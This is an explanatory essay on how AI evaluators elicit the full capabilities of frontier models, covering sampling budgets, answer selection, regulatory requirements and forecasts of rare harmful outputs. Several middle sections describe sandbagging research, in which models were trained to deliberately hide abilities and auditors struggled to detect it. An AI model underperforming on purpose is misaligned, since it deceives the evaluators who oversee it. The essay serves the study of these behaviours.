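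First answers fall short by very different amounts on different tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than usual and let them keep submitting new answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased the success rate by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points, although the researchers used only twelve problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair real software, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.

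Much of this comes from working for longer, which is different from searching through lower-ranked answers. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. Ten runs did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) but hardly better on FrontierMath (65% against 63%), where three of the newer models did worse with ten. On all five tests compared, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that drawing many short answers is becoming a less effective way to find out what a model can do.

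### Who picks out the right answer?

The weakest premise is that evaluators can recover the shortfall without knowing the answers. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was right. In the other half, they told it only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first submission was right in about 24% of runs. Further submissions raised the share of runs with a right answer to about 50% with feedback and 33% without it.

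In a test, the feedback "wrong, try again" comes from the answer key, which someone asking such a question elsewhere usually doesn't have. This feedback would help even a model that was only guessing, because it rules out wrong answers one at a time.

Even the 33% depends on the key, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was right, including one the model later replaced. When the researchers scored only one submission per run, success rates fell on most tests. The largest drop was on a set of medical questions, where models reached a good answer and then abandoned it. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some tests.

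The premise holds when someone can check the result without the answer key. In capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking ability, the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system, and finding it proves that the attack worked. An attacker gets similar confirmation from a real system, so it is fair to count the best of many attempts. For the Volvo B58, someone could check each answer against a catalogue of buses, but with the catalogue they wouldn't need the model.

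Many dangerous tasks fall in between. Someone who follows a faulty laboratory procedure may discover the fault, but only after using up time and materials. Ten candidate procedures are therefore much less useful to that person than ten candidate programs are to a programmer with a test suite.

So the argument is a good reason to use repeated sampling in programming, formal proofs and hacking, but a weak reason to credit a model with facts that appear only in its lower-ranked answers. For facts, evaluators do better with methods that change the first answer, such as letting the model reason, because then nobody has to choose among candidates.

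### Whose ability is it?

Elicitation often adds something to the model, which makes it harder to tell whether a test measures the model's own ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses to typical inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to give such responses, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

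Other kinds of help are harder to classify. A trained scorer brings in information from answers that someone else marked. People may also step in during a test. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. It succeeded, but a person had to help once when the agent forgot where it had stored some login details. Kapoor and colleagues favour such help when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability they are testing, but warn that it can make an agent look more independent than it is.

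Further training can make it even harder to tell hidden ability from new ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied a model called Oak, which another team had trained to hide some of its ability on a set of hacking exercises. Oak scored 13 points higher when given a password that removed the restriction, and about 35 points higher when trained on a single worked example instead. The additional gain of about 22 points was either new ability or ability that even the unlocked model had failed to show. At tic-tac-toe, the same kind of training brought most models close to a perfect score, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

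For a risk evaluation, where the ability comes from matters less than whether an attacker could provide the same help. Testing a model with a French dictionary is realistic because anyone can buy one, but giving it an answer key is not. A claim about what the model itself knows must meet a stricter standard. One check is to give the same help to a much weaker model. If that model improves just as much, the help probably supplied most of the ability.

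### Restoring abilities that researchers have hidden

Nobody knows the full abilities of an ordinary model, so nobody can tell how much an evaluation method misses. Researchers avoid this problem by taking a model with a known ability and training it to hide that ability. They call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on one good example often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples.

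Rewarding right answers also worked without any examples, if the researchers could tell which answers were right and the model already produced some. It worked less well on mathematics problems, because the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved them, so there were few right answers to reward.

The quality of the examples mattered too. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their own hidden level. This is a problem when testing for abilities that the people writing the examples lack. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model may do best with strategies no human would use, so training it to imitate people could hide what it can do.

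Hofstätter and colleagues reported in 2025 that prompting and further training could restore hidden abilities but that steering, which adds a fixed change to a model's internal activity, could not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got a form of steering to work by setting a few internal signals to the values they have when the model answers honestly, rather than adding a fixed change. In eleven locked models, this restored between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. It failed on models with a different kind of lock, which redirects their internal activity again at every step.

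The method requires a sample of honest behaviour. For the eleven models, that sample came from using the password, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who has the password doesn't need elicitation. That study instead got its sample by prefilling the model's reply. Prefilling restores part of the hidden ability, but some leading closed models now reject it.

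In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, one team prepared five models and made two of them underperform on some tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two from prompts, transcripts and probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly suspected all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single example restored the hidden performance of both underperforming models, but the team didn't have time to try this on the hacking exercises for one of them, Oak, so the result for Oak came only after the experiment had ended.

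These experiments show that evaluators can often restore a strong ability that training has hidden, though Taylor and colleagues caution that models which underperform for other reasons may be harder to restore. The results also have little bearing on lower-ranked answers. A locked model answers well as soon as it gets the password, but nothing suggests that the right prompt would get an equally reliable answer about the Volvo B58 from Gemma.

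### What the rules ask for and what developers disclose

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed official standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

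The code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". Under this definition, an evaluator doesn't have to prove that an ability was in the model all along. According to the summary of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the model's expected use and to the abilities of people who might misuse it. The summary lists computing budgets, tools, prompts and further training as examples but gives no amounts.

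The AI Security Institute, a government body, includes generating several answers and choosing the best in its list of elicitation techniques. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. In its checklist, the institute asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into the elicitation and report negative results. McFadyen and colleagues describe the institute's recent hacking tests of models including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Each model had five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens per run for capture-the-flag exercises, and was told when it had succeeded.

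Outside evaluators may not be able to do as much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on the timing of external reviews and reviewers' access.

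Developers' disclosures vary widely. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about their leading models of 2025:

| Model | Attempts reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pass@5 on some virology questions |
| GPT-5 | pass@12 on hacking exercises |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts on hacking tests |
| Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max | No elicitation methods mentioned |

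Readers can't compare scores from such different tests. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts would have a pass@5 of 41%, a pass@12 of 72% and a 99.5% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only one testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation.

Readers need to know who chose among the model's attempts, as well as how many there were. In a hacking exercise, capturing the flag shows which attempt succeeded. In virology, a pass@5 score credits the model if graders find one good answer among five, but a user without their expertise might pick a bad one.

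### When one output in a million matters

In the cases so far, a rare right answer has been of little use unless someone could pick it out, but a harmful output can do damage without anyone choosing it. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files once in a million tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of missing this. Over a billion tasks, it will happen about 1,000 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such events from small tests. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the harmful behaviour, even if no sampled output has shown it. The chance of at least one harmful output across n different queries is then

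risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the coverage formula, except that each attempt has its own probability. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test probably won't include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore studied how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They found that the magnitude of its logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

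Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a behaviour with probability 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the probability will be about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000. A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would then appear in about one of every 60 replies to the riskiest query.

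The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each forecast relies on only the ten riskiest queries in the test, so it can change a lot with the choice of queries. It also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, but real attackers change their approach when it fails.

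A user seeking dangerous information again has to choose among the model's answers. In one of their measures, Jones and colleagues count an output as useful if it contains a particular keyword. The user might receive the right instructions once and wrong ones many times, with no way to tell them apart. The forecasts are therefore more informative about actions that do harm by themselves than about knowledge that a user still has to recognise as correct.

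### Costs, inflated scores and false alarms

Thorough elicitation can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on their iPhone app, with only $25 going to development and nearly all the rest to an agent that kept checking whether Apple had approved the app. They say an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. Such tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so evaluators may see only one success, which proves that a task is possible but is little evidence of how often the model would manage it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates per dollar where possible. The expense is easiest to justify when an underestimate would be dangerous, and hardest when extra effort adds as little as it did on SWE-Bench Pro.

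Elicitation can also inflate scores when an evaluator tries several prompts and reports the best result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whichever of sixteen prompts is used. If the results are independent, the best of the sixteen scores will average about 59% by luck, so reporting it would overestimate the model by about 9 points. Evaluators should choose the prompt, like a threshold, using questions that don't count toward the score.

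The same problem may have affected the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. Their evaluators trained each model for many rounds on one example and kept the round with the largest gain on the test. Two honest models gained 10 points on one test each, perhaps partly through luck, and the evaluators still suspected one of them of hiding its ability.

Overestimating a model can also do harm, since a developer might delay a useful model or make it refuse harmless requests. A gain in an honest model doesn't mean that the model was hiding ability. But if the 10 points hold up on new questions, the model can do better than its first score, and a risk evaluation should count them whenever an attacker could do the same training.
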